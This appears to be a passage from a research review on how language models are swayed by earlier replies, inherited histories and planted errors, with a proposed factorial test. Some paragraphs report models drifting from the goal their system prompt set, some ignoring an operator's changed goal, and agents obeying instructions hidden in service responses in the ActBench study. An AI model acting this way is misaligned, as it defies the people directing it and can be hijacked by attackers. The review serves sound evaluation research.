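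A separate test measured how often models adopted a false claim as their answer. On maths problems it had previously solved correctly, Qwen2.5 72B adopted the claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. The 83% figure is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which the same model usually recovered from a false step in its reasoning. The low rate for outside claims depends on the instructions. When the claim was presented as a memory, adoption rose from 3.3% to 70% if a sentence told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

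### Fitting the results together

In all of these experiments, models tend to give text more weight, or examine it less, when it appears to be their own. The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than 70 points, and much of the variation seems to depend on how easily the model can settle the question without the text. Qwen3.5 35B, which rarely gave way to any argument, was hardly affected by a note that the argument was its own. Llama 3.1 8B gave way nearly every time, so the note could hardly raise the rate. The two models most affected, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, were between these extremes. The large effects on moral dilemmas also fit this explanation, because a model can't check its position on a dilemma against a fact.

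It is harder to explain why another model's answer did not influence Gemma. In the experiments on contextual drag, failed drafts by other models sharply lowered accuracy, even though they were in the user's message. The difference is probably that Gemma received only a letter, "a" or "b", which is useful only if the model treats its source as reliable, while a failed draft contains a complete method that a model can follow regardless of the source.

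If that is right, authorship should matter more for short claims than for long solutions. The influence of a short reply such as "1934" would depend heavily on its stated author, while a page of working or code would have much of its effect whoever was named as the author. Nobody has tested this directly by varying both the length of the text and its stated author.

### Continuing another model's work

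Developers sometimes switch models partway through a task, for example when a cheap model hands over to a stronger one. The new model then receives a history that it didn't write, usually under its own role label. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to invest in environmentally friendly companies instead. The researchers measured drift on a scale from 0 to 1:

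drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in profitable stocks − money in green stocks) / total budget

If the whole budget is invested, this measure is the share in green stocks. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 rounds, while seven newer model configurations barely did. The researchers then gave the newer models the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving money the wrong way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered.

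In a harder version, the system prompt told the model to reduce emissions at first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase and the first ten rounds after the switch, and then the model being tested took over. When the first phase lasted 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also did so when the first phase lasted 16 rounds.

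However, the models inherited the shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought as well as its text. In the harder version, most of them put each new budget into profitable companies but didn't sell the green shares they already held. A model that never read the earlier messages might also leave an existing portfolio alone. Giving a new model the same shares with no history would show how much of the drift comes from the conversation. Clearer instructions also had some effect, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt made explicit that the budget included shares already held.

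The inherited history did much less harm in a hospital simulation, where the task was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure from staff, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The other models may have recovered easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio and each new ordering can replace the last one entirely.

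Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they changed the goal in its system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash switched at once, even though it had continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. So another model's history can mislead a model, and some models can disregard their own. The two tests differ in too many ways to show which kind of history has more influence.

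### Proposals that the user rejected

Users also raise ideas that shouldn't affect the answer. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 split conversations so that the user proposed a change and then rejected it. In one example, the user is buying four bags, asks about buying two instead, and decides to keep four. The correct total is still $300, but a model that uses the rejected number gets $150.

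The researchers compared this with conversations that had two clarifying questions in the same place and with conversations where the user accepted the change. They also wrote single-message versions, where the proposal and the decision follow the complete task. The table gives average accuracy for eight models.

| Added to the task | One message (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7 | 55.4 |
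| Two clarifying questions | not tested | 51.0 |
| A proposal that the user accepts | 85.1 | 49.9 |
| A proposal that the user rejects | 84.2 | 47.4 |

Rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 8.1 points in the longer conversations. Clarifying questions that left the task unchanged lowered it by 4.5 points, so rejected proposals lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points more than ordinary extra discussion did. The multi-turn results also mix user text with assistant text. The user phrases the proposal as a question, and the model answers it before the user decides, so the rejected number may also appear in the model's reply.

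The single-message version avoids this problem because it contains no earlier replies, but accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. A user who writes "Could it have been 1934? No, ignore that" could therefore cause an error even if the assistant never suggested that date.

Chen, Chen and colleagues also looked at conversations that a model got right without the proposal and wrong with it. The rejected content appeared in 59.6% of these wrong answers. This doesn't prove that the rejected content caused the errors, but in many of the tasks it was a specific number or function name that the model was otherwise unlikely to use. When the user accepted a change instead, the old requirement appeared in 31.0% of the new errors.

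The effect varied widely between models. Calculated from the results for each kind of task, the overall loss in split conversations was about 19 points for Qwen3-8B, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Repetition made the effect worse. In a further test of four models, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while four clarifications lowered it by 8.1.

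### The authority of an earlier reply

Some model developers publish rules about which text a model should obey. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and can come from OpenAI, developers, users or other sources. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which it has since revised, OpenAI (2025) asks models to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

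Ranking instructions by who gave them doesn't determine which claims a model should treat as true. "The bridge opened in 1934" is a claim, so a model can follow every instruction in the right order of priority and still repeat it. If the user asks for the date "according to the passage" and the passage gives a different one, a model that answers 1934 has failed to carry out the instruction, rather than given priority to the wrong person's instruction.

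Menon and colleagues found that how well a model follows the system prompt over the user message doesn't reliably predict whether it resists a misleading history. They gave models a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most easily misled by an inherited history. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user instead, yet they readily abandoned their own earlier course when the system prompt changed.

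## Explanations for the pull of earlier replies

A model that has the passage about the bridge in its context could still answer 1934 for several reasons. More than one of the explanations below may apply to the same reply, but each leads to a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What the model would be doing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Continuing a pattern, as if its earlier replies were worked examples | New replies resemble old ones in wording, layout or structure, more so with repetition |
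| Inference about the writer | Predicting what the writer of this transcript would produce next | Mistakes lead to new and different mistakes |
| Learned consistency | Standing by its own answers because training rewarded this | The pull depends on whose answer it is, and chat training strengthens it |
| Saved computation | Reusing a result instead of working it out again | The pull is strongest when the answer is hard to work out afresh |

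### Copying through attention

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. For token i, a head gives a weight α to that token and each one before it, then adds up what it takes from them:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij · v_j

The weights add up to 1, and v_j is the information that the head takes from token j. If a head gives most of its weight to "1931" in the passage while the model writes its answer, information about that year reaches the answer.

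Some attention heads specialise in copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, induction heads. If the current token appeared earlier in the context, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token more likely to come next. Suppose the earlier reply contains "opened in 1934", the passage contains "opened in 1931", and the model has just written "The bridge opened in". An induction head could match these words to either text and promote the date that follows. The earlier reply will often be the closer match, because a model tends to phrase a new reply much like its last one.

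Rewording the earlier reply might not prevent copying. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), building on work by Feucht and colleagues, distinguishes attention heads that match exact tokens from those that copy whole words as concepts, as in translation or paraphrase. Switching off a small set of concept-copying heads made models much less accurate at choosing pronouns, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect.

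Wan and colleagues suggest that agents treat their earlier replies like the worked examples that people put in prompts. To measure this, they averaged the attention weights of all the heads in the model's final layer, then added up each new token's weights on tokens within about five places of the same position in earlier replies. They call this diagonal attention because it appears as diagonal lines on a chart of the weights. As conversations grew longer, attention to earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

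A longer conversation contains more replies, which would by itself raise the total attention they receive. But it also contains more user messages, and the total attention to those didn't rise. The diagonal pattern is harder to interpret. Agents often write in a fixed layout, so the tenth token of one reply may have the same function as the tenth token of the next. A model could attend to the earlier token to keep the layout while choosing a different action.

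Several results from experiments with planted errors fit the copying explanation. Repeating a wrong option made models more likely to choose it, and new attempts at the Game of 24 kept some of the structure of failed ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention may predispose models to reuse parts of a draft without copying all of it. Trust in the draft can't be the whole cause, because new attempts still resembled the draft when the prompt labelled it as wrong.

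Copying explains the effect of distance less well. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, ordinary models became worse at copying random sequences as the gap between the original and the copy grew. But in the experiments that blanked one reply at a time, a reply's distance from the final question hardly affected the outcome. Copying could still explain this if the model copies the mistake from each reply into the next, because it would then have a recent copy to work from.

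### Continuing a careless writer

Language models first learn to predict text of all kinds. A page with many mistakes probably has a careless writer, so a model that predicts it well should predict more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for their running-total task, in which wrong totals in the history led to new errors that copying an old total can't explain. The explanation also fits their finding that larger models were no less affected, since larger models are better at predicting how a text will continue.

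Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected, and Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The models may also have treated each turn as a separate problem, since their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals. If the second reason is correct, their resistance is weak evidence about whether other models are imitating a careless writer.

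The wrong totals could also mislead a model about the task. The instructions describe addition, but a history full of wrong totals looks like examples of some other rule. Attributing the same wrong totals to a different writer could test this. The errors should persist if the model was confused about the rule, but not if it was inferring its own carelessness.

A generally careless writer would make mistakes on every topic. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied whether behaviour persists from one question to the next. They built conversations from existing sets of questions, usually placing similar questions next to each other, and recorded whether each reply contained a wrong answer, a refusal or sycophancy. They measured persistence as the sum of two probabilities:

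persistence = P(present now | present before) + P(absent now | absent before)

If the previous reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. The researchers also took the model's internal vector at the first token of each answer. They averaged these vectors separately for replies with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. In their account, a large angle makes the model's behaviour hard to change, because changing it requires a large rotation. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, persistence and angle had a correlation of 0.78.

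This account has a problem, because a model with no memory of the conversation would also show persistence if similarly hard questions came in runs. Simhi and colleagues therefore further tested Llama 3.1 by comparing its replies to the same questions when the behaviour had and hadn't occurred in the previous turn. The third column below gives the sum of the two probabilities from that test.

| Behaviour and question set | Persistence, three models | Persistence, same questions | Angle, three models |
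|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.03 | 10–12° |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.03 | 6–14° |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.17 | 43–67° |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.05 | 34–54° |
| Sycophancy, user is right | 1.33 | 1.20 | 15–28° |
| Sycophancy, user is wrong | 1.14 | 1.13 | 23–28° |

The two persistence columns cover different models and selections of questions, so only large differences between them mean much. Refusals had the largest angles but lost most of their persistence when the questions were the same. Much of that persistence probably came from runs of requests the model would have refused anyway. Almost no persistence remained for wrong answers.

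When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the angles stayed about the same, but persistence was only slightly higher where the angle was larger. A large angle therefore isn't enough to make a model persist. These conversations provide little evidence that one wrong answer makes a model more error-prone in general. The stronger effect in the running-total task came from many errors on a single repeated task.

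### A learned preference for consistency

Chat training could teach a model to repeat its earlier answers, for instance if the people rating its replies disliked contradictions. The pull would then depend on who gave the earlier answer, as it did in many of the experiments on authorship. But copying could produce the same dependence, because the markers that label a message as the assistant's are tokens, and an attention head could learn to attend to the text that follows them.

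A better test is to compare chat models with the base models from which developers made them. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this for three base models in a study of 22. Each model received two different yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the second:

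κ = ℓ(second answer | first was Yes) − ℓ(second answer | first was No)

Here ℓ is the log-odds that the model answers yes. If κ is positive, the second answer moved in the same direction as the first.

| Model | Average change in the probability of "Yes" (points) | Pairs with positive κ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 9 | 63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 9 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15 | 93 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 9 | 48 |
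| Qwen3 4B, base | 7 | 74 |
| Qwen3 4B, chat | 17 | 52 |
| Qwen3 4B, later chat version | 17 | 12 |

Chat training can't be the only cause of the pull of earlier replies, because base models already showed it. Chat training strengthened the pull in one model family, weakened it in another and left it unchanged in the third.

Chat training made positive values of κ less common. A model that copied "Yes" would have a positive κ for every pair, and the base version of Mistral came close to this. A model that preferred consistent answers would have a positive κ for questions that agree and a negative κ for questions that conflict, as the chess questions do. The figures of about 50% for several chat models could reflect such a preference.

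The later version of Qwen3 4B doesn't fit either pattern. κ was positive in 12% of pairs when the system prompt asked the model to answer as an adult taking a survey, and in 81% when the prompt described a helpful assistant. The questions meant the same thing under both prompts, so a simple preference for consistency can't explain the reversal. Inference about the writer might explain it, because the prompts describe different speakers.

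Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. The vector at the first answer differs between "Yes" and "No" answers, and the difference points in a similar direction for different questions. Armstrong removed this direction by setting each vector's component along it to an average value across a band of layers. This left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the chat models.

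This is the strongest causal evidence so far about how an earlier answer influences a later one, but it comes only from binary questions where the context contained no passage that settled them. An answer such as the year 1934 may not leave a comparable signal. Removing the direction also changed how some models answered a single question with no history, so the direction seems to carry part of a general leaning towards yes or no.

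The signal was also spread across more attention heads in larger models. Ten heads accounted for the whole effect in the base models and the smallest chat models, but only 28–40% of it in the two models with 70 billion parameters or more. A few copying heads are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect in large models.

### Reusing earlier work

Earlier replies can also save a model from solving part of a problem again. If models use them this way, removing them should hurt performance most where they contain a lot of useful work. Code scores fell when Li and colleagues blanked the replies, which fits this explanation, although a model could also need its old code just to know what the user wants changed.

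In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) suggest why models might depend on text they can look back at. They studied eight models on conversations in which users ask for services such as hotel or restaurant searches, using probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors. Where the user had stated a value, such as a price range, a probe identified it 96–99% of the time. Just before the model wrote its search, a probe identified the value 18–31% of the time. This rose to 62–94% once the researchers supplied the name of the field to fill in.

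The models apparently didn't keep all the current values ready at the point where they acted, and may have fetched each one when they needed it. In the bridge example, a model would likewise have to fetch the year from somewhere, and a short earlier reply that already gives it as an answer is a convenient source.

Repeating information closer to the question can greatly improve accuracy. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could recall pairs of items after a stretch of other text. Restating the correct pairs every 128 tokens raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 0% to 99.8% in one of the longer tests. In a shorter test, a probe could read the correct answer from the final layer in 74% of the trials that a model got wrong, so the information had reached that layer but hadn't determined the model's answer.

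An accurate earlier reply could help in the same way as these restatements. The researchers also designed a version with wrong restatements, which would be closer to the bridge example, but reported results only for correct ones. If a model followed wrong restatements just as often, that would be good evidence that it uses nearby text instead of looking up the original.

Lin and colleagues tested whether a model could still use an earlier reply when it needed to. During a maths problem split across several messages, the user asked the model to make up a whole number and remember it, then at the end asked for the sum of that number and the problem's answer. The copy of Qwen3-8B they had trained to rely less on earlier replies scored 82.5%, the same as without the extra number. A model can therefore rely less on its earlier guesses and still retrieve a number that appears only in its own reply.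 Lin and colleagues report no score for the untrained model.

### When deference is reasonable

Let E be the evidence, a the earlier reply and y the correct answer. By Bayes' rule:

p(y | E, a) = p(y | E) × p(a | E, y) / p(a | E)

If the model produced the reply from E alone, knowing the correct answer as well tells us nothing more about what the reply was likely to be. Then p(a | E, y) = p(a | E), the fraction equals 1, and:

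p(y | E, a) = p(y | E)

An ideal reader with the passage should therefore ignore the earlier reply when working out the date, unless the reply was based on something that is no longer in the context, such as a retrieved document. In that case, the reply may be the only remaining source of a fact.

Real models sometimes misread the evidence. Suppose a fresh reading of the passage is right with probability f, the earlier reply is right with probability g, and their errors are independent. If they give different years, the odds in favour of the fresh reading are:

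f(1 − g) : g(1 − f)

A fresh reading of a simple date might be right 95% of the time (f = 0.95). If the model wrote its earlier reply before it had all the facts, that reply might be right 70% of the time (g = 0.70), and the odds favour the fresh reading by about 8 to 1. If both are right 90% of the time, the odds are even. If the question is hard and a fresh reading is right only 60% of the time, an earlier reply with g = 0.90 is six times as likely to be the correct one.

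In one maths test, a single planted number made Qwen3-8B fail most of the problems. The model normally solves about nine in ten of them, so an earlier solution would usually be as reliable as a new one, and relying on it to some extent was reasonable. But the problem was still in the context, so the model could have checked the number before using it.

The two readings won't be fully independent, because a model may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. When its answers agree, the second therefore adds less support than an independent reader's answer would.

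A model makes good use of earlier replies if it keeps the right ones much more often than the wrong ones. A model that kept 80% of both would look consistent, but that consistency wouldn't help it find the correct answer. Gemma made good use of earlier replies on the easy question about even numbers, where it changed a planted wrong answer far more often than its own correct one. The results on contextual drag are less encouraging. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy and wrong ones lowered it, as one would expect if models rely on drafts without reliably distinguishing the correct ones from the wrong ones.

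### Whether the model still uses the evidence

One possibility is that earlier replies draw attention away from the evidence. Lin and colleagues compared the two with a ratio:

R = log[(D_user + ε) / (D_self + ε)]

D_user is the average attention that the tokens of the final answer give to each token of the user's facts. D_self is the same average for the parts of earlier replies that contain guesses or premature answers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A higher R means relatively more attention to the facts.

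For Qwen3-8B on split maths problems, R was 1.45. With natural logarithms, this means each token of the user's facts received about four times as much attention as each token of the earlier guesses. The model still solved only 65.9% of the problems, compared with 90.2% when given the full prompt. In the copy trained to rely less on earlier replies, R rose to 2.49, or about 12 times as much attention. Lin and colleagues treat the ratio as a description, not a causal explanation. They also point out that all the evidence came from the user, so we can't tell from R whether the model was responding to the text's content or its role label.

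Their masking test on the model's own wrong answers is stronger evidence because it changed what the model could use. They measured how much masking changed the margin between the length-adjusted log-probabilities of the correct answer and the earlier wrong one. The margin moved towards the correct answer by 0.861 in the 324 conversations where the model had leaned towards its wrong answer, and by 0.005 in the other 213.

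Sorting the conversations by this margin could exaggerate the contrast, because unusually low margins would tend to rise after any disturbance and high ones would tend to fall. But sorting can't explain the average shift of about 0.52 across all 537 conversations.

Dokme and Heck instead blocked later tokens from attending to the place where the user had stated a value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, depending on the model, while blocking other text of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The models' correct answers depended on the user's original statement, even when it came several turns earlier. This doesn't show that the models also used the statement in the cases they got wrong.

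Outdated statements also kept some influence. Dokme and Heck compared conversations in which a value was still current with matched ones in which the user had replaced it. Masking the original statement reduced the models' relative support for the value by 14.66 log-probability units when it was current and by 6.31 when it was out of date. Masking the only mention of a value should lower its support in either case, so the difference between the two reductions is more informative than either one alone. It indicates that the models gave the old value less weight after the update.

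The old values also caused errors. In cases where a model had searched with an outdated value, the researchers masked the old statement and let the model try again. This corrected 17 of 28 errors by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while masking unrelated text corrected only 7–11%. The outdated statements came from the user, so old text can mislead a model even if the model doesn't favor its own words.

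### Why attention weights don't establish cause

A head's output depends on both the weight α and the information v, so a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little. For example, many models give a large share of their attention to the first token of the context, even when it has no bearing on the answer. Attention could also result from the model's choice. A model that already favours 1934 might attend to that year in its earlier reply, and the weights alone can't show which came first.

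Information from the earlier reply can also reach the answer indirectly. A token in the user's next message can pick it up, and the answer can then attend to that token without attending to the reply. Armstrong's results suggest this happens. Removing the shared direction at only the first answer, in a layer partway through the model, left 16–88% of the effect, because later tokens had already picked up part of the signal.

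Researchers can test for cause by masking text, removing a direction or replacing internal vectors (patching). These changes can also damage the model. When Armstrong removed the direction at every token, Gemma 2 27B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal level. Leaving the first token unchanged limited the increase to 10%, and the effect of the earlier answer still disappeared. This second test helped rule out the possibility that the effect had disappeared because the model was broken.

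Li and colleagues looked for an internal signal that would identify influential replies in function calls, code and table captions. They compared cases where blanking a reply had improved the outcome with cases where it had made no difference. The amount of attention Qwen3-14B gave to a reply didn't distinguish the two groups. How attention shifted after a reply was blanked helped distinguish them only for function calls, and how changes spread through the model's later internal states helped only for code.

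Comparing replies within the same conversation gave a more consistent result. Blanking an influential reply changed the internal states slightly more than blanking one that didn't matter. Li and colleagues then patched some of those states back to their original values in the captioning task to see whether this would undo the improvement, but the results were inconclusive.

The mechanism may differ between tasks. For instance, a function call could be easy to copy almost word for word, while code may depend more on reusing earlier work. But these tests could also have missed a signal that the tasks share, because they covered one model and three tasks, and only 46 of the 118 conversations in the main analysis contained both kinds of reply.

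## How to tell missing evidence from a copied answer

To tell missing evidence from a copied answer, a tester can change only the text the model reads. This works with any model, while inspecting a model's internals requires access to its weights and relies on signals that differ from task to task. The tester keeps the wording of the final question fixed, changes the passage and the earlier replies separately, and counts the answers. Running every combination makes this a factorial test, a standard design for separating causes that may act together.

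For the bridge, the final message could be "According to the passage, in what year did the bridge open? Reply with the year only." Three versions of the passage and five of the history make 15 combinations.

| Part | Version | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Absent | No passage |
| Passage | Original | A passage with the true year, 1937 |
| Passage | Altered | The same passage with the year 1931 |
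| History | None | No earlier question or reply |
| History | Neutral | An acknowledgement as long as the planted reply |
| History | Correct | A reply with the year in the passage |
| History | Wrong value A | A reply that gives 1934 |
| History | Wrong value B | A reply that gives 1940 |

In every version with a history, the user has already asked about the opening date once, and only the assistant's answer varies, so each comparison isolates one factor. If there is no passage, the "correct" reply gives 1937.

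| Change | Kept the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absent to altered passage | No history | Whether the passage affects the answer |
| Original to altered passage | No history | Whether the model reads the date or remembers it |
| No history to neutral replies | Altered passage | The cost of extra turns and length |
| Neutral replies to wrong value A | Altered passage | The effect of what the reply claims |
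| Wrong value A to wrong value B | Altered passage | Whether answers follow the year in the reply |
| Neutral replies to a correct reply | Altered passage | How much an accurate reply helps |

The role swap comes last. It moves the sentence "The bridge opened in 1934", unchanged, from the assistant's reply to the user's message, a tool result or another model's output.

For most diagnoses, testers need only the altered passage with every history except the correct reply, plus one set of runs without the passage, rather than all 15 combinations.

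### Building the passages and replies

The altered passage has to be consistent with itself. If it mentions that work on the Golden Gate Bridge began in 1933 but gives 1931 as the opening date, a model that answers 1937 may be reacting to the contradiction rather than repeating its earlier answer.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) explains the difference between two earlier findings by the quality of the altered text. Models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, which changed only the answer in each passage. Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the new answer, and models followed those 96% of the time. The two studies also tested different models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, rewriting every sentence that bears on the date takes little effort.

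The runs without a passage show whether the model has memorised the date. Since "according to the passage" makes no sense there, a tester should also ask the question once without those words. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a check like this with 2,146 prompts per model. They also tried a more lenient check that compared the probabilities of the right answer and a random wrong one. Every model gave the right answer a higher probability at least half the time for every kind of fact, but guessing would also score 50%, so the lowest scores are not evidence of knowledge, and asking for the year outright is a stricter check.

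Lin and colleagues made each neutral reply by repeating a fixed list of acknowledgements, such as "The input has been received", and cutting the text to exactly as many tokens as the reply it replaced. Li and colleagues matched the number of words instead, which is easier but less exact.

The planted year should be believable, but the model should rarely give it when it hasn't been planted. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell copies from ordinary errors. The year should stay the same in every run, as it did in Lin and colleagues' test, and it mustn't appear anywhere else in the passage or the user's messages.

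### From results to a diagnosis

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The text that reached the model lacks the passage, and adding it corrects the answer with the same history | Evidence absent |
| With the passage and no history, the model often gives a wrong year other than 1937 | Evidence not understood |
| With the altered passage and no history, the model answers 1937 | Memorised knowledge |
| Neutral replies lower accuracy about as much as wrong replies do | Length or format |
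| Neutral replies do little harm, but the model answers 1934 after a reply with 1934, and 1940 after a reply with 1940 | Copied state |

You can check for missing evidence without an experiment by reading the exact text that the software sent to the model. The user's screen isn't enough, because the software may have cut an old message or retrieved the wrong document. Handa and Azad found that searches in split conversations never retrieved about two-fifths of the needed passages, so this check can save a lot of work.

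If the model has the passage and no conversation history but still gets the year wrong, shortening the passage to the sentence that contains the date can narrow down the cause. An improvement suggests the model had trouble finding the sentence. If the answers stay wrong, the sentence or the question may be ambiguous.

Some of a model's wrong answers may be copies, while others come from memory. A planted error can also lower accuracy even when the model doesn't repeat it, as in the running-total experiments. The wrong answers would then be scattered over many years and shouldn't be counted as copies. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to record which wrong year the model gave.

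### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks the bridge question 200 times in each of four conditions, always with the altered passage. The table gives percentages of answers, and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Answer | No history | Neutral replies | 1934 planted | 1940 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (correct) | 92 | 90 | 61 | 62 |
| 1934 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 1940 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
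| 1937 (memorised) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Any other year | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With no history, the model is right 92% of the time, so it can find and understand the date. With neutral replies in the history, it is right 90% of the time, so the extra turns lower accuracy by two points at most, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 runs. When 1934 is planted in an earlier reply, accuracy falls to 61%.

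The copying rate compares the planted condition with the neutral one:

copying rate = p(1934 | 1934 planted) − p(1934 | neutral) = 30 − 1 = 29 points

Each column adds up to 100%, so any fall in correct answers has to appear as a rise in wrong ones:

fall in correct answers = copying rate + rise in all other wrong answers

90 − 61 = 29 + 0

Copying therefore accounts for the whole drop. If accuracy had fallen to 61% but only 12% of answers had been 1934, the copying rate would have been 11 points, and the other 18 points of the drop would have come from new errors.

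The calculation uses totals, so it can't identify individual copies. Some runs that would have given 1937 may now give 1934, while an equal number that would have been correct now give 1937. The calculation also doesn't show that every wrong answer is a copy. With 1934 planted, 39% of answers are wrong, compared with 10% after neutral replies, so the planted error explains about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

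With 200 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the copying rate is about 22 to 36 percentage points. This result applies only to this question and passage, and supporting a claim about a model in general would require testing many passages, each with its own planted value.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used the same subtraction to find hints that changed a model's answers. They asked the model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more common.

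Planting 1940 in the earlier reply tests whether the model is copying that reply. In the table, answers of 1934 fall from 30% back to 1% and answers of 1940 rise to 28%, for a copying rate of 27 points. If answers of 1934 had stayed at 30%, something else in the conversation would have to explain them, such as another date in the passage.

To check where the correct answers come from, the tester restores the passage's original year, 1937, and leaves 1934 in the history. If the model had been using the passage, most of its answers should change from 1931 to 1937, while the copied answers stay at 1934. A result of 70% for 1937 and 27% for 1934 would fit the diagnosis. Copying might have become slightly less common because the model's memory now agrees with the passage.

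The tester then removes the passage but keeps the planted reply, and the model answers 1934 in 80% of runs, compared with 30% when the altered passage was in the context. The model therefore does use the passage, which prevents most of the copying.

For the role swap, suppose 12% of answers are 1934 when the sentence is in the user's message, and 1% when a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it. The copying rate is then 11 points, compared with 29 when the sentence is in the assistant's message. About 18 of those 29 points would depend on how the transcript presents the sentence. Each role needs its own neutral version because moving a sentence to a different message also changes the order and length of the turns.

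### Four ways to change an agent's history

A chat conversation is only text, so anyone with the transcript can return to an earlier point in it. An agent may have edited files or sent messages before it makes a mistake, and restoring the text doesn't undo those actions. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) proposes as a standard that researchers save the agent's whole situation partway through a task, including its files and running programs, then change only the history it reads and let it continue.

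| Manipulation | What happens to the history | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history | The researcher corrects its errors or substitutes an error-free version | 1934 becomes 1931 |
| Provenance swap | Identical text comes from a different source | The user's message contains the claim about 1934 |
| Placebo | Inert or idealised text of the same length takes its place | The reply becomes an acknowledgement |
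| Counterfactual injection | The researcher inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary | 1934 replaces a correct reply |

Inert and idealised text test different things, although both count as placebos here. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which models played repeated games where they could cooperate or exploit each other. Replacing nearly all of the 80 earlier rounds with invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. Those records gave the model a good example to follow, so the increase reflects more than the removal of a bad one. Likewise, replacing the model's earlier answer about the bridge with a correct reply would give it a good example, whereas a neutral reply would only remove the bad one.

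They argue for rerunning the agent mainly because one can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. An example comes from their own work on ActBench, a collection of agent runs in which attackers hide harmful instructions in material that the agent reads. Of the unsafe actions, 84.9% followed instructions hidden in responses from online services, but such responses carried the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so this share is about what one would expect if the source made no difference. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high with service responses as with local files (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02).

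Changing the history while keeping the files the same measures only the effect of the history, but the files can also hurt the agent's performance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents worked on several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from correctly repaired code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their earlier work. Correcting the transcript would not repair that code, and the agent would then read about a successful repair while working on broken files, which would never happen naturally.

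The paper also describes an experiment that nobody has run. It would use eight versions of the history to separate the effects of length, errors and authorship. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that even with 288 saved states and three runs of each version, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8–10 points or more. The user's messages and the tool results stay the same in every version, so the experiment can't show whether an agent lacked evidence or misread it. That would require changing the evidence too, as the bridge test does with the passage.

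### When a replay isn't a replay

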